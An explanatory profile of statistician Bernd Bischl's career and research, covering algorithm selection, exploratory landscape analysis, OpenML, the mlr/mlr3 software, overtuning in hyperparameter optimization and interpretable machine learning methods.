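# Bernd Bischl: career, collaborators and public views, from TU Dortmund to LMU Munich and the Munich Center for Machine Learning

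## Who is Bernd Bischl, and how did he get from Dortmund to a chair in Munich?

Bernd Bischl is a German statistician and machine-learning researcher who holds the Chair of Statistical Learning and Data Science at Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität (LMU) Munich. LMU Munich's *Prof. Dr. Bernd Bischl* lists his research interests as automated machine learning, model selection, interpretable machine learning and statistical software. He leads the group behind mlr, a machine-learning framework for the programming language R. He also co-founded OpenML, an online platform for sharing machine-learning experiments, and co-directs the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML).

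Bischl's doctoral work in Dortmund dealt with how developers divide their data, how long they tune a model and which rival models they compare it with. These choices affect measures such as accuracy, which people checking an AI model usually start from and have to decide whether to believe. Later, in Munich, his group developed methods for finding out how a model arrives at its predictions.

### Career

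Bischl studied computer science, artificial intelligence and data science in Hamburg, Edinburgh and Dortmund. According to the CV on his LMU Munich page, he studied for his master's degree in Data Sciences at TU Dortmund's Department of Statistics from 2005 to 2009. A scholarship in a graduate school of the German Research Foundation (DFG) then paid for three years of doctoral work. He became a research fellow at Dortmund's Chair of Computational Statistics in July 2012 and received his doctorate in August 2013 with the highest grade, *summa cum laude*.

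Bischl then held two interim professorships (*Vertretungsprofessuren*). German universities often fill a vacant professorship this way for a semester or two, with a stand-in who teaches and examines as a professor would but has no claim to the post. His first was at LMU, in computational statistics, from April to September 2014. The second was back in Dortmund, in mathematical statistics and its industrial applications, until March 2015. The LMU post was at pay grade W2 and the Dortmund one at W3, the higher grade, which normally goes with a chair, a professorship with its own staff and budget. In his last month in the Dortmund post, he was second referee of *Automatische Modellselektion in der Überlebenszeitanalyse* (Lang, 2015), a thesis on automatic model selection for survival data. Michel Lang, who wrote it, became one of his regular co-authors.

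LMU appointed Bischl professor of computational statistics in June 2015. The post was a W2 professorship with tenure track, so it could become permanent if he passed the university's evaluation. He has held his W3 chair since May 2020.

### Hyperparameters, resampling, algorithm selection and AutoML

A learning algorithm has settings, called hyperparameters, that people must choose before training starts. One example is the depth of a decision tree. If the tree is too deep, it memorizes its training data, and if it is too shallow, it misses real patterns. No formula gives the right depth in advance, so people try several values and compare the results. Bischl, Binder and colleagues surveyed ways to automate this search in *Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021).

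Comparing the results requires a reliable estimate of how each version will do on new data. Resampling provides one by splitting the data into a training part and a test part, training on the first, measuring the error on the second, then repeating with other splits and averaging the errors. In fivefold cross-validation, the analyst cuts the data into five parts and uses each once as the test set. But anyone who tries a thousand settings on the same splits will probably find one that suits those splits by luck. Bischl was still working on this problem in 2024. LMU Munich's *Automated Machine Learning and Optimization* lists a paper he wrote that year with Nagler, Schneider and Feurer. According to its title, reshuffling the splits during the search can improve how well the tuned model generalizes.

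Algorithm selection means choosing, for a given problem, the algorithm expected to perform best on it. Rice posed the task formally in 1976. *Automated Algorithm Selection* (Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues, 2018) defines it as finding a rule that assigns an algorithm to each instance in a set of problems, choosing from a set of algorithms, so that overall performance on a given measure is as good as possible. Selection would be pointless if one algorithm were always best, but according to COSEAL, a research network on algorithm configuration and selection to which Bischl belongs, none is. Researchers have found empirically that different algorithms perform best on different instances of nearly every hard problem they have studied closely. Kerschke and colleagues think it is wrong to attribute this to the "no free lunch" theorem, as people often do, because the theorem covers arbitrary problems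 and the ones people want to solve are not arbitrary.

Each setting of a tunable algorithm counts as a separate algorithm, so tuning amounts to selecting an algorithm from a very large, sometimes infinite, set. AutoML, or automated machine learning, is software that does both tuning and selection in place of a human expert.

### The thesis and Claus Weihs

Bischl's dissertation, *Model and Algorithm Selection in Statistical Learning and Optimization*, consists of nine papers and a 37-page framing text, a format known in Germany as cumulative. It addresses the problem that nobody knows beforehand which method will work best on real data, and that most methods have hyperparameters that can change their performance drastically. There are too many possible models to try one by one. People who optimize engineering designs face much the same problem with their search algorithms. For both, Bischl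 proposed replacing manual trial and error with methodical use of computing power, and using machine learning to discover structure in the search space that the search could exploit. The papers applied this to engineering, music data and black-box optimization.

Bischl and his co-authors also tried, without much success, to improve support vector machines, classifiers that rely on a "kernel", a function measuring how similar two data points are. They searched for better kernels using genetic programming, which breeds formulas by mutation and recombination. The search could rediscover common kernels that perform well, but even the improved version gave what Bischl called "disappointing results" on the benchmark problems.

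The thesis closes with his R packages, in particular BatchJobs and BatchExperiments, which let a statistician describe a large computational study in R and send the pieces to a cluster. For example, a hypothetical but ordinary study that tests ten algorithms with 50 settings each, on 20 datasets with tenfold cross-validation, requires 100,000 model fits.

His advisor was Claus Weihs, and Jörg Rahnenführer was a referee. According to TU Dortmund's *Prof. Dr. Claus Weihs*, Weihs took a doctorate in mathematics, then worked from 1985 as a statistics consultant at the chemical company Ciba-Geigy in Basel and rose to head his department. He took over Dortmund's Chair of Computational Statistics in 1995 and was dean of the faculty from 2009 to 2012, almost exactly the years of Bischl's scholarship.

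TU Dortmund's *Prof. Dr. Claus Weihs* (2025) lists papers that Weihs and Bischl wrote together from 2007, when Bischl was still a master's student, to 2018. The first was about combining classifiers that each separate only two classes. Later ones deal with recognizing phonemes in popular music, simulating hearing aids, classifying particle-physics data and training support vector machines on large datasets. Across these subjects, a fairly constant concern is how to choose a classifier and its settings, and how to evaluate that choice. Bischl and Weihs addressed evaluation directly in a 2012 paper with Olaf Mersmann and Heike Trautmann, which dblp, a computer-science bibliography, lists as *Resampling Methods for Meta-Model Validation with Recommendations for Evolutionary Computation*.

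### Exploratory landscape analysis

The best-documented part of the Dortmund work concerns black-box optimization, which means finding the input that gives a function its lowest value when nobody has a usable formula for the function. One can only choose inputs and evaluate the function at them. In engineering, each evaluation may be a long simulation, so it is important to use few of them. Researchers picture the function as a landscape whose heights are the function's values. Some landscapes are a single smooth bowl, while others have hundreds of valleys, and an optimizer that is quick on the bowl can get stuck in the wrong valley.

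Experts who know a landscape well can judge properties such as whether it has many local optima ("multimodality") or an overall slope toward the best region. For new problems, where that knowledge is missing, Mersmann, Bischl and colleagues, including Weihs, proposed estimating such properties from a small sample in *Exploratory Landscape Analysis* (2011). They spread test points evenly over the input space, evaluated the function at each, and computed 50 numerical features in six classes.

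To test for convexity, the procedure takes two sampled points, picks a random point on the line between them, and checks whether the function's value there is below the weighted average of the values at the two ends. It does this 1,000 times, and the share of cases below the average estimates the probability that the landscape is bowl-shaped. Another class of features records how well linear and quadratic regressions fit the sample. For the local-search features, the procedure starts a simple downhill search from many points and counts the distinct places where the searches end. The remaining classes describe the distribution of function values, how easily a classifier can separate the low-lying regions from the rest, and how steep and curved the surface is.

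The team tested the features on the Black-Box Optimization Benchmark (BBOB), a standard collection of 24 artificial functions that its designers had sorted into five families. They used a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict a function's family from its features. Some features require many extra function evaluations, with the convexity check alone needing 1,000. The team therefore used an evolutionary algorithm to search for feature sets that kept the error, the number of evaluations and the number of feature groups low. Small samples were enough for most purposes, and in ten dimensions some feature sets predicted the family without error.

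That result overstates how well the method works, as Mersmann and colleagues pointed out themselves. BBOB contains several shifted or rotated variants of each function, and the cross-validation put variants of the same function in both the training and the test data, so the classifier was always tested on functions similar to ones it had trained on. In a small follow-up, they held out all variants of a function together and predicted its degree of multimodality on a four-step scale with about 73% accuracy. On the easier task of predicting whether a function had more than one optimum, the error stayed below 4%. The two experiments had different targets, so the perfect score and the 73% are not directly comparable, but the stricter split more closely resembles applying the method to a new problem. This also illustrates why resampling took up so much of the thesis, since the way the data are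 split determines what the accuracy figure measures.

The team traced some of the errors to the benchmark. For instance, none of the other functions was similar enough to the linear slope for a classifier to learn from. The team suggested filling such gaps by generating new test functions with chosen features. The idea seems to have lasted, since a 2024 paper listed on the MaRDI portal's *Bernd Bischl* page uses neural networks as benchmark functions and optimizes them for exploratory landscape features.

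### When some mistakes cost more than others

The 2011 paper did not go as far as choosing an optimizer, a step it called "more of a vision". Bischl, Mersmann and colleagues took that step in *Algorithm selection based on exploratory landscape analysis and cost-sensitive learning* (2012). An invented example shows the problem with the obvious approach, which is to train a classifier to name the best optimizer for each problem and count how often it is right.

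| | Optimizer A | Optimizer B |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 100 evaluations | 110 evaluations |
| Problem 2 | 10,000 evaluations | 200 evaluations |

Always choosing A and always choosing B are equally good if we only count mistakes, since each is wrong on one problem. But choosing A on problem 2 wastes 9,800 evaluations, while choosing B on problem 1 wastes 10.

Bischl and colleagues therefore treated selection as cost-sensitive classification, which gives every possible choice of optimizer a separate score on each problem. The score was the optimizer's expected runtime, meaning all evaluations spent over a series of runs divided by the number of runs that reached the target. If three runs use 300, 500 and 1,200 evaluations and the third one fails, the expected runtime is 2,000 divided by 2, or 1,000. Failed runs thus count against an optimizer. The team used one-sided support vector regression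 to estimate each optimizer's score from the landscape features, and then picked the optimizer with the lowest estimate. During training, the method penalizes an estimate only if it is too high for the best optimizer or too low for one of the others. The team demonstrated the approach on the problems and optimizers of the 2009 and 2010 BBOB workshops.

In the invented table, A needs 10,100 evaluations across both problems and B needs 310, so B is what the field calls the single best solver. A perfect selector would need 300. Almost the entire gain comes from dropping A, and choosing problem by problem saves only 10 more evaluations. If computing the features requires a sample of 100 evaluations per problem, the perfect selector needs 500, which is more than the 310 needed to use B every time. Selection is worthwhile only where the optimizers have very different strengths and the features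 require few evaluations.

Kerschke and Trautmann (2017) showed on a larger scale that both conditions can hold, in *Automated Algorithm Selection on Continuous Black-Box Problems By Combining Exploratory Landscape Analysis*. They credited the 2012 paper with demonstrating the potential of the features. From the published results of 129 optimizers, they assembled a portfolio of 12 and trained selectors on the BBOB functions in two to ten dimensions. Their best selector needed, on average, less than half as many evaluations as the single best solver. Their sample used 50 points per dimension, about as many as an evolutionary optimizer evaluates in its first generation, so such an optimizer can reuse them.

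Their study also raises a doubt about the expected runtimes used in the 2012 paper. The BBOB data often contain a single run per variant of a function, so expected runtimes pool variants whose landscapes can differ considerably. Kerschke and Trautmann called this practice "very questionable" but followed it for comparability. *Benchmarking Feature-based Algorithm Selection Systems for Black-box Numerical Optimization* (2021) later found expected runtime less reliable for comparing selectors than a measure based on the first successful run. *On the Influence of the Feature Computation Budget on Per-Instance Algorithm Selection* (2026) addresses another open question, the amount of computation the features require.

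## What did he build with Joaquin Vanschoren and others to make experiments comparable?

Bischl and three colleagues proposed OpenML, a website where researchers share datasets, precisely defined tasks and the results of their experiments. *OpenML* (Vanschoren, van Rijn and colleagues, 2014) described why machine learning studies were hard to compare. They regularly contradicted each other because researchers had favored different datasets or ignored the effects of dataset size and tuning. Often nobody could rerun an experiment because the code or the data was missing. If two groups test the same algorithm on the same dataset and get accuracies of 91% and 88%, they may have split the data differently, chosen different hyperparameters or run different versions of the code, and their papers seldom give enough detail to tell. Bischl's doctoral work on algorithm selection had depended on fair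 comparisons between methods.

### How OpenML began

Joaquin Vanschoren is a machine-learning researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology. Before OpenML, he worked on an experiment database that collected results from different users and let anyone query them. It covered only classification, and researchers had to transcribe their experiments into XML, a structured text format, which was a tedious task. Competition platforms such as Kaggle also gathered comparable results, but competitors typically did not share their code during a contest. The OpenML team wanted to let researchers upload results from the software they already used by adding a few lines of code.

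Accounts differ on who founded OpenML. TU Dortmund's *OpenML journal paper selected as "Best of 2025" by the Patterns journal* names Vanschoren, Jan van Rijn, Bischl and Luis Torgo as founders in 2013. Leiden University's *This platform is making machine learning more transparent and accessible* credits van Rijn, who works at Leiden, and describes OpenML as a PhD project that grew. Dortmund's account is probably more complete, because the same four people wrote the 2014 paper.

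*OpenML* (Bischl, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2025), a review of the platform's first decade in the journal *Patterns*, gives the most detailed account of who did what. It dates the start of development to 2012. Vanschoren managed the project and led work on the website, and van Rijn led work on the server. Bischl led the initial design with both of them, started the R interface in 2013, and shared the community and funding work with Vanschoren from the beginning. Giuseppe Casalicchio took over most of the R development in 2015. When the team set up the Open Machine Learning Foundation in 2018, Bischl joined its steering committee. He seems to have contributed more to the design, the R interface and the organization than to the platform's core code.

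### One experiment, from dataset to collection

The 2014 paper uses a dataset called "anneal" as an example. When someone uploads a tabular dataset like this one, OpenML gives it a version number and computes more than 70 of its characteristics, such as the number of missing values.

A dataset doesn't specify what to predict or how to measure success, so the next step is to define a *task*. The task for the anneal dataset is to predict the column "class" under tenfold cross-validation. It includes a file that assigns the rows to folds, so everyone who downloads the task trains and tests on the same splits.

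A *flow* describes the algorithm, for instance a decision tree in R, along with its hyperparameters and the other software it needs. The user trains the tree on their own computer and uploads a *run*, which contains the predictions and the settings that produced them. The server then calculates accuracy and other measures from the predictions, so they are calculated the same way for every user.

Finally, a *collection* groups related tasks or runs. OpenML-CC18, for example, consists of 72 classification tasks that meet set criteria. A researcher who reports results on all 72 can't leave out the datasets on which a new method does badly.

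Other people can then reuse the runs. Bischl and his co-authors downloaded hundreds of evaluations of a support vector machine on a single dataset and plotted how its accuracy depended on two hyperparameters, without training any new models. People can also find odd results by browsing, such as the random forest in the 2014 paper whose performance fell as it gained more trees, although extra trees should help or make no difference.

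Bischl and Vanschoren also wrote *ASlib* (2015) with nine others, applying the same idea to algorithm selection. ASlib is a library of data sets, each recording how several solvers performed on the same problems. Researchers can test a new selection method on these records without running the solvers, which saves a lot of computing. According to *Frugal Algorithm Selection* (2024), some of the sets took more than 100 days of processor time to collect, and a few took up to three years. ASlib grew from 17 sets in release 2.0 to 44 by 2024.

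### Who uses OpenML, and for what

For the *Patterns* review, the team searched Google Scholar for papers that cite any of four core OpenML publications and found 1,789. The co-authors divided these among themselves, read them and filled in a questionnaire about how each had used the platform. They dropped papers from 2025, because the year was still in progress, and any they couldn't access or that weren't in English, which left 1,528.

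| What the paper did | Papers | Share co-written by core OpenML contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Used datasets | 1,127 | 11.0% |
| Used benchmark collections | 194 | 27.8% |
| Used stored results | 66 | 28.8% |
| Uploaded results | 27 | 74.1% |
| Uploaded datasets | 23 | 69.6% |
| Only cited OpenML | 319 | 7.2% |

According to the review, OpenML has "inspired over 1,500 publications". This is slightly overstated because a fifth of them only cite it, but the search also missed anyone who used the platform without citing one of the four publications. The figures for website traffic are less certain, as the review gives 300,000 unique users a year and Leiden University gives 120,000 unique visitors.

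The table also shows that researchers mostly use OpenML as a library of datasets. The project's original purpose was sharing results, but the search found only 27 papers in more than ten years that uploaded any, and core contributors co-wrote all but seven of them. Bischl and colleagues suggest that researchers have little incentive to upload, and that many find it too much trouble to register a task and a flow first. Tools that log experiments in the background have proved more practical, but they don't guarantee reproducibility either.

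The team acknowledges that experiments on OpenML can still be hard to reproduce. OpenML stores the data, splits, settings and predictions, but a model from 2015 may not load in today's version of the same software. Researchers can pack their code and all the software it needs into a container, but a container that downloads its data from OpenML stops working if the server's interface changes. For a while the team kept the server compatible with all older code, then stopped because this was too great a burden for a project that depends on volunteers. Almost all of the project's funding has been in kind, such as server space and working hours.

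Errors in the data are another problem. Anyone can upload a dataset, usually without review, so a task may have the wrong target column or a description that omits something important. The team relies on users to report mistakes and on curated collections to direct people to sound datasets.

### mlr and mlr3

OpenML fixes the task, but researchers still have to run their algorithms on it in a consistent way. R has many machine learning packages, which tend to have their own function names and data formats. mlr, short for "machine learning in R", gives them a common interface. In *mlr*, Bischl, Lang and colleagues (2016) described a version of the package that covered more than 160 learning algorithms and could also tune them. A user can replace a decision tree with a support vector machine without changing the data splits, the tuning method or the error measure. Bischl's co-authors on the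 paper were Michel Lang, Lars Kotthoff, Julia Schiffner, Jakob Richter, Erich Studerus, Giuseppe Casalicchio and Zachary Jones.

Two years later, in 2018, the developers started again from scratch with mlr3, which they released in July 2019. According to mlr3's *Introduction and Overview*, mlr's design made it hard to add new features, especially pipelines, and R had changed a lot. Lang was the first author of the paper that introduced mlr3, and Bischl was the last.

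A pipeline joins data preparation and the learning algorithm into one unit, which matters for honest testing. If an analyst picks the 20 most predictive columns from a whole dataset before starting cross-validation, the test rows have already influenced the choice, so the accuracy will look too good. If the pipeline includes this selection, the software repeats it within each training part without using the test rows.

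mlr3 treats tuning in the same way. A learner that tunes itself counts as an ordinary learner, so the user can put it inside a further round of resampling. The inner splits serve to choose the hyperparameters, and the outer ones to test the result on data that the tuning never touched. Statisticians call this nested resampling.

OpenML's R interface works with models from mlr and mlr3. A user can download a task, run an mlr3 learner on its fixed splits and upload the predictions. Sebastian Fischer joined the project in 2022 to write a successor to the original R package.

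In the spring of 2026, Bischl's group published papers on two extensions of mlr3 that were already in use. *mlr3torch* (Fischer, Burk and colleagues, 2026) describes one that adds neural networks, which R users otherwise often have to run through Python. A network becomes another mlr3 learner, so researchers can compare it with a random forest on the same data splits or tune it with the same tools. Training is about as fast as in the underlying torch library, except for very small networks. The developers expect people to use the extension mainly for research and data analysis, and less for running finished products.

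Becker, Schneider and colleagues (2026) presented the other extension, *mlr3mbo*, as the successor to *mlrMBO*, which Bischl, Richter and colleagues (2017) had written for mlr. Both packages perform Bayesian optimization, which can tune hyperparameters when each trial takes a long time. The program tries a few settings, then fits a fast statistical model that predicts the error of untried settings and how uncertain each prediction is. It uses these predictions to pick the next setting, tries it, updates the model and repeats.

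A common rule is to pick the setting with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which it would beat the best error so far, counting any worse result as zero. Suppose the best error is 20%. Setting A will almost certainly give 19.5%, so its expected improvement is 0.5 points. Setting B is equally likely to give 16% or 26%, so its expected improvement is half of 4 points, or 2. The program tries B, even though B's average error of 21% is worse than A's.

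Becker and colleagues found that mlr3mbo performs about as well as the leading optimizers, including SMAC3, HEBO and Optuna. They ran the comparison on YAHPO Gym, a benchmark from Bischl's group that predicts the outcome of each trial from stored results, many of them on OpenML datasets. They had also used YAHPO Gym to choose mlr3mbo's default settings, so a comparison on an unrelated benchmark would be more convincing.

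### When tuning makes a model worse

LMU Munich's page on the group's AutoML research includes the question of whether automated tuning leads to better outcomes. Shared data splits don't settle this, because a setting can still score best by luck on the validation data, which is used to compare settings. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) set out to measure how often this does harm. The paper won the best paper award at that year's AutoML conference (MCML, 2025).

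This invented example of a search illustrates what they measured. Each row is a setting that had the lowest validation error so far, and its test error comes from data not used in the search.

| Best setting so far | Validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| First | 22% | 21% |
| Second | 20% | 20% |
| Final | 19% | 23% |

Tuning has cut the validation error from 22% to 19%, but the test error has risen from 21% to 23%. Overtuning is the test error of the final choice minus the lowest test error in the table, so here it is 3 points. To compare different searches, Schneider and colleagues divide this by the largest improvement in test error that the search achieved over its starting point. The second setting was 1 point better than the first, so the relative overtuning is 3. They call overtuning severe when this value is above 1, which means the user would have done better to keep the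 first setting.

The 4-point gap between the final validation and test errors is a separate matter. Validation error is mainly used to rank the settings. If every setting did exactly 4 points worse on the test data, the ranking would still be right and the search would pick the best one.

For its main analysis, the team used seven public collections of existing tuning results instead of running new searches. The collections recorded both validation and test performance and covered many datasets and several kinds of model. About 60% of the searches the team counted had no overtuning. Relative overtuning was below 0.1 in 70% and severe in about 10%. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected more than half of the searches and was severe in over 15%.

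These percentages exclude the roughly 38.5% of searches that never improved the test score by at least 0.001, because dividing by the improvement makes no sense when there was hardly any. The search in the table would also have been excluded if it had gone straight from the first setting to the final one, even though tuning had plainly made the model worse. The share of all tuning that makes the model worse could therefore be higher or lower than 10%.

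Two papers from late 2026 present the problem as less serious. In *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026), a comparison of tuning methods, validation and test results improved together, and no method overfitted enough to need stopping early. Curves for whole methods could hide overfitting in a minority of searches, though, and Schneider and colleagues found it in only a minority. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) examined tuning directly on the test data. This inflated accuracy on every benchmark, but only mildly compared with the effect of splitting the data differently, and the same setting often came out best whether or not the test data was used for tuning. The paper recommends that researchers disclose the practice, which seems sensible because a model tuned on the test data has an unfair advantage over one that wasn't.

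Schneider and colleagues examined 14,400 random searches on ten datasets more closely to find out what drives overtuning. The main risk factors were small datasets and flexible models. In their statistical model, the odds of any overtuning were about five times as high for CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, as for a simple linear model. Using 5,000 data points instead of 500 cut the odds by nearly half. Longer searches raised the odds at first, and then the effect leveled off.

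Better resampling reduced overtuning most reliably. Repeating fivefold cross-validation five times lowered the odds of overtuning by about 38% compared with a single split, but it requires 25 model fits per setting instead of one. Bayesian optimization led to overtuning slightly more often than random search, but the cases were milder. Stopping the search early helped only a little. Reshuffling the splits during the search, as proposed in the group's 2024 paper, slightly increased overtuning overall but clearly reduced it in searches that used a single split and scored models by ROC AUC.

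Bischl and Feurer have since joined Sietse Schröder, Mitra Baratchi and van Rijn to test such remedies more widely. Their preliminary findings appear in the program for COSEAL's May workshop (COSEAL, 2026). Some remedies work where overtuning is worst, as with small datasets or a single split, but they may make the final model worse where overtuning is weak or absent.

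## How did his group come to work on interpretable machine learning, and what did it find?

A well-tuned model can predict accurately without anyone knowing how it arrives at its predictions. Interpretable machine learning (IML), also called explainable AI, provides methods for finding out. Bischl's group began publishing on IML in 2018, mainly through Christoph Molnar and Giuseppe Casalicchio.

### Molnar and Casalicchio

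Molnar studied statistics at LMU, then worked in Switzerland, first at a startup and later part-time in medical research. He recalled in DataTalks.Club's *Interpretable Machine Learning* that he read a paper about LIME on a day off. LIME explains one prediction of a complex model by fitting a simple model around it. He looked for an overview of the subject and found none, so he started writing one. In a January 2019 Leanpub interview, *Christoph Molnar, Author of Interpretable Machine Learning*, he said it turned into a book and then into a doctorate.

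Christoph Molnar had already started his book *Interpretable Machine Learning* when he joined Bischl's group as a doctoral student in October 2017. He put it online chapter by chapter and published it himself. Molnar is the book's only author, but Bischl co-wrote all nine papers on Molnar's LMU page, *Christoph Molnar*. One of those papers has the same main title as the book, so the two are easy to mix up.

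Molnar's dissertation, *Model-Agnostic Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022), brought together ten papers on methods that work with any model because they need only its inputs and outputs. Bischl supervised the dissertation and was its first reviewer. Molnar passed the oral exam in July 2022, after he had left LMU and started writing books full-time.

Casalicchio joined the group before Molnar and worked on OpenML's R interface and on mlr. According to his LMU page, *Dr. Giuseppe Casalicchio*, he finished his doctorate in early 2019, on benchmark experiments, model evaluation and the "emerging field" of IML. He has led the group's interpretability research as a postdoc since March 2019. The first IML publication on his list is iml, an R package he wrote with Molnar and Bischl in 2018, so it looks as if Molnar brought the subject with him and Casalicchio kept it going after Molnar left.

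### The 2020 survey

In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl traced the field back to linear regression, which Gauss, Legendre and Quetelet used in the early nineteenth century. Statisticians usually restrict a model in advance, which keeps its parts easy to interpret. Machine learning practitioners fit a flexible model and use cross-validation to decide how complex it should be. The resulting model often predicts well but is harder to interpret. Research on interpretation grew rapidly from around 2015.

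The survey sorted the methods by what they examine. Some examine a model's components, such as the weights of a linear regression or the branches of a decision tree. Each of these works for only one kind of model, which makes them awkward to use in AutoML, where the search for the best model covers many kinds. Other methods change the inputs and record how the predictions change. Surrogate methods, such as LIME, train a simple model to imitate the complex one and then interpret the simple model.

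Molnar and his co-authors thought the field had reached "a first state of readiness", but they listed several unsolved problems. Many methods gave no margin of error, although both the model and its explanation come from limited data. Drawing causal conclusions was also a problem. For example, wet ground today helps predict tomorrow's weather because today's weather influences both, but wetting the ground would not make it rain. Features that depend on each other could make explanations misleading. There was also no accepted definition of interpretability, so it was hard to say whether a new method explained a model better than an old one.

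Since then, the group has worked mostly on uncertainty and dependent features. Molnar's thesis includes work on when an explanation of a model can be used to draw statistical conclusions about the world, which requires the strong assumption that the model is unbiased. In March 2026, members of the group released a preprint on xplainfi, an R package for feature importance and statistical inference, according to MCML's *Research Group Bernd Bischl*.

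Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl had proposed measuring how many features a model uses, how strongly they interact and how complicated their individual effects are. An analyst can then tune a model for these qualities as well as for accuracy. This is useful, but these qualities are easier to count than interpretability, and measuring them doesn't settle what interpretability is. Causality has had less attention, at least in the interpretability work, and no title on Casalicchio's publication list mentions it.

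### Permutation feature importance

Permutation feature importance, first proposed for random forests, measures how much a model depends on a feature to predict well. The analyst computes the model's error on test data, shuffles the feature's values across rows, and computes the error again. If the error rises from 0.20 to 0.30, the feature's importance is 0.10. Shuffling is random, so it's best to repeat it several times and average the results.

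A feature can have a permutation importance of zero because it doesn't help to predict new cases, yet still change the model's predictions. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) showed this in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*. They trained a model on 20 columns of random numbers to predict another, unrelated random column, and the model overfitted. Permutation importance on test data was zero for every feature. But SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features, showed that the model was using several of them.

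Correlated features cause a different problem. Suppose a model predicts a health risk from height and weight. Shuffling the two columns separately creates records of people who are 2 meters tall and weigh 40 kg. The training data contain nobody like that, so the model's predictions for these records may be very wrong, and the rise in error partly reflects those unrealistic combinations. *PFI, LOCO and Correlated Features*, a chapter of an online book from LMU, gives an example with bike rentals, in which shuffling the weekday turns a Wednesday into a non-working day.

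The usual correlation coefficient detects only straight-line relationships, so checking it beforehand is not enough. It can be zero even when one feature is the square of another. The pitfalls paper recommends adding at least one measure that also detects curved relationships.

A common remedy is to shuffle conditionally, for instance by swapping weights only among people of about the same height. Molnar, König, Bischl and Casalicchio developed a version that uses decision trees to find suitable subgroups. This makes the artificial people realistic, but it also changes the meaning of the score, which now measures how much weight adds to the prediction once height is known.

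If two features contain nearly the same information, both can have high ordinary importance and almost no conditional importance. Someone who removed both because of their low conditional scores could ruin the model. Ordinary importance better shows which features the model uses, while conditional importance better shows which features add information that the others don't. Conditional importance also requires a good estimate of how the features depend on each other, which is hard to get when there are many features.

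### When an average hides the effect

A partial dependence plot shows whether a higher value of a feature raises or lowers the prediction, which importance scores don't show. To draw one, the computer sets the feature to the same value in every row of the data, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other values.

The average can be misleading when features interact. The pitfalls paper has an artificial example in which three features vary independently and evenly between −1 and 1, and the target is

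Y = 3X₁ − 6X₂ + 12X₂·[X₃ ≥ 0] + noise,

where the bracket equals 1 if X₃ is at least zero and 0 otherwise. When X₃ is negative, raising X₂ by one unit lowers Y by 6. When X₃ is positive, it raises Y by 6. The two halves cancel out, so the plot for X₂ is almost flat, as though the feature did nothing.

Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* with a method called GADGET, which they also presented at a 2025 conference. GADGET computes a separate curve for each row, splits the data so that the curves within each part are as similar as possible, and splits the parts again if that helps. In the artificial example, a single split at X₃ = 0 would recover both slopes. In real data on bike rentals, the effect of the hour of day differed between working and non-working days, which the overall curve had hidden.

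The group's earlier method, REPID, found regions for one feature at a time, so an analyst interested in five features could get five different divisions of the data. GADGET can find one division for several features together. It also works with two other kinds of effect plot, including accumulated local effects (ALE). An ALE plot cuts a feature's range into short intervals, measures how the prediction changes across each interval for the rows that fall in it, and adds up the changes. Because the feature's value changes only slightly for each row, ALE largely avoids unrealistic combinations such as a 2-meter, 40-kg person.

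### Which data to draw the curves from

Practitioners disagree about whether to compute these plots from training data or data held out of training. Training data are more plentiful, but the model may have overfitted to them. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) tested both options in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, along with cross-validation, which computes a curve on each held-out part and averages the curves.

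They split the average squared error of a curve into squared bias and variance. Bias is a consistent deviation from the truth, and variance is how much the curve changes from one sample to the next. Both can come from the model or from computing the curve on limited data. For partial dependence, the variance due to limited data is inversely proportional to the number of rows. For ALE, it depends on the number of rows in each interval, which can be very small.

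The team used three artificial settings with known formulas so that it would know the true curves. It generated samples of 1,250 and 10,000 rows and trained two kinds of model, each in a well-tuned version and a deliberately overfitted one. It repeated every combination 30 times with new data. The table gives the total variance for one feature in one setting with 1,250 rows, using XGBoost, a tree-based method like CatBoost.

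| Plot and model | Training data | Held-out data | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence, tuned | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.019 |
| Partial dependence, overfitted | 0.086 | 0.112 | 0.046 |
| ALE, tuned | 0.034 | 0.094 | 0.030 |
| ALE, overfitted | 1.025 | 4.660 | 0.657 |

Held-out data did worst in every comparison. The held-out set had only 250 rows, so curves computed at 100 points had just two or three rows per ALE interval. Bias from reusing the training data was negligible, even for overfitted models. Heiß and colleagues conclude that training data are safe for these plots and often preferable, and that cross-validation is a good choice if the model may be overfitted.

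The comparison slightly favors training data, because the models explained with training data learned from all 1,250 rows and the others from only 1,000. For the tuned model's partial dependence curve, about half of the extra variance with held-out data came from the model itself rather than from having fewer rows to draw the curve. Still, an analyst with a fixed amount of data faces the same trade-off. The team tested only two kinds of model and a handful of features, so the advice may not carry over to data with hundreds of columns. It also doesn't apply to permutation importance, which measures error and so needs test data if the aim is to learn which features help predict new cases. Heiß won a best student paper award for the study at the XAI 2026 conference, according to MCML's *#bischl*.

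### Equally good models, different explanations

Even a precise explanation describes only one model, and another may predict just as well in a different way. A Rashomon set is the group of models of one type that perform nearly as well as the best one. *CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several types of model at once. The name comes from CASH, short for combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimization, the problem Bischl addressed in his doctoral work.

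The team used nine datasets and drew 8,000 random settings for each learning algorithm, including decision trees, neural networks and XGBoost. A model belonged to the set if its error was at most 5% above the lowest error found, so if the lowest error was 0.200, the limit was 0.210. Training every candidate takes a lot of computation, so the team also developed a search method that trains some of them and predicts which others belong. On average, it identified the members more accurately than random sampling or ordinary Bayesian optimization.

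One of the datasets was COMPAS, which researchers use to study predictions of whether defendants will reoffend. For this dataset, the search found a set of 178 XGBoost models, 66 neural networks, 33 decision trees of one type and a few other models. Ewald and colleagues computed permutation importance for each model and scaled it so that the top feature scored 1. A yes-or-no feature recording whether someone had no prior offenses had an importance between 0.25 and 0.6 in most models. In a conventional Rashomon set made up only of small decision trees, its importance was close to 0 or close to 1 in most models.

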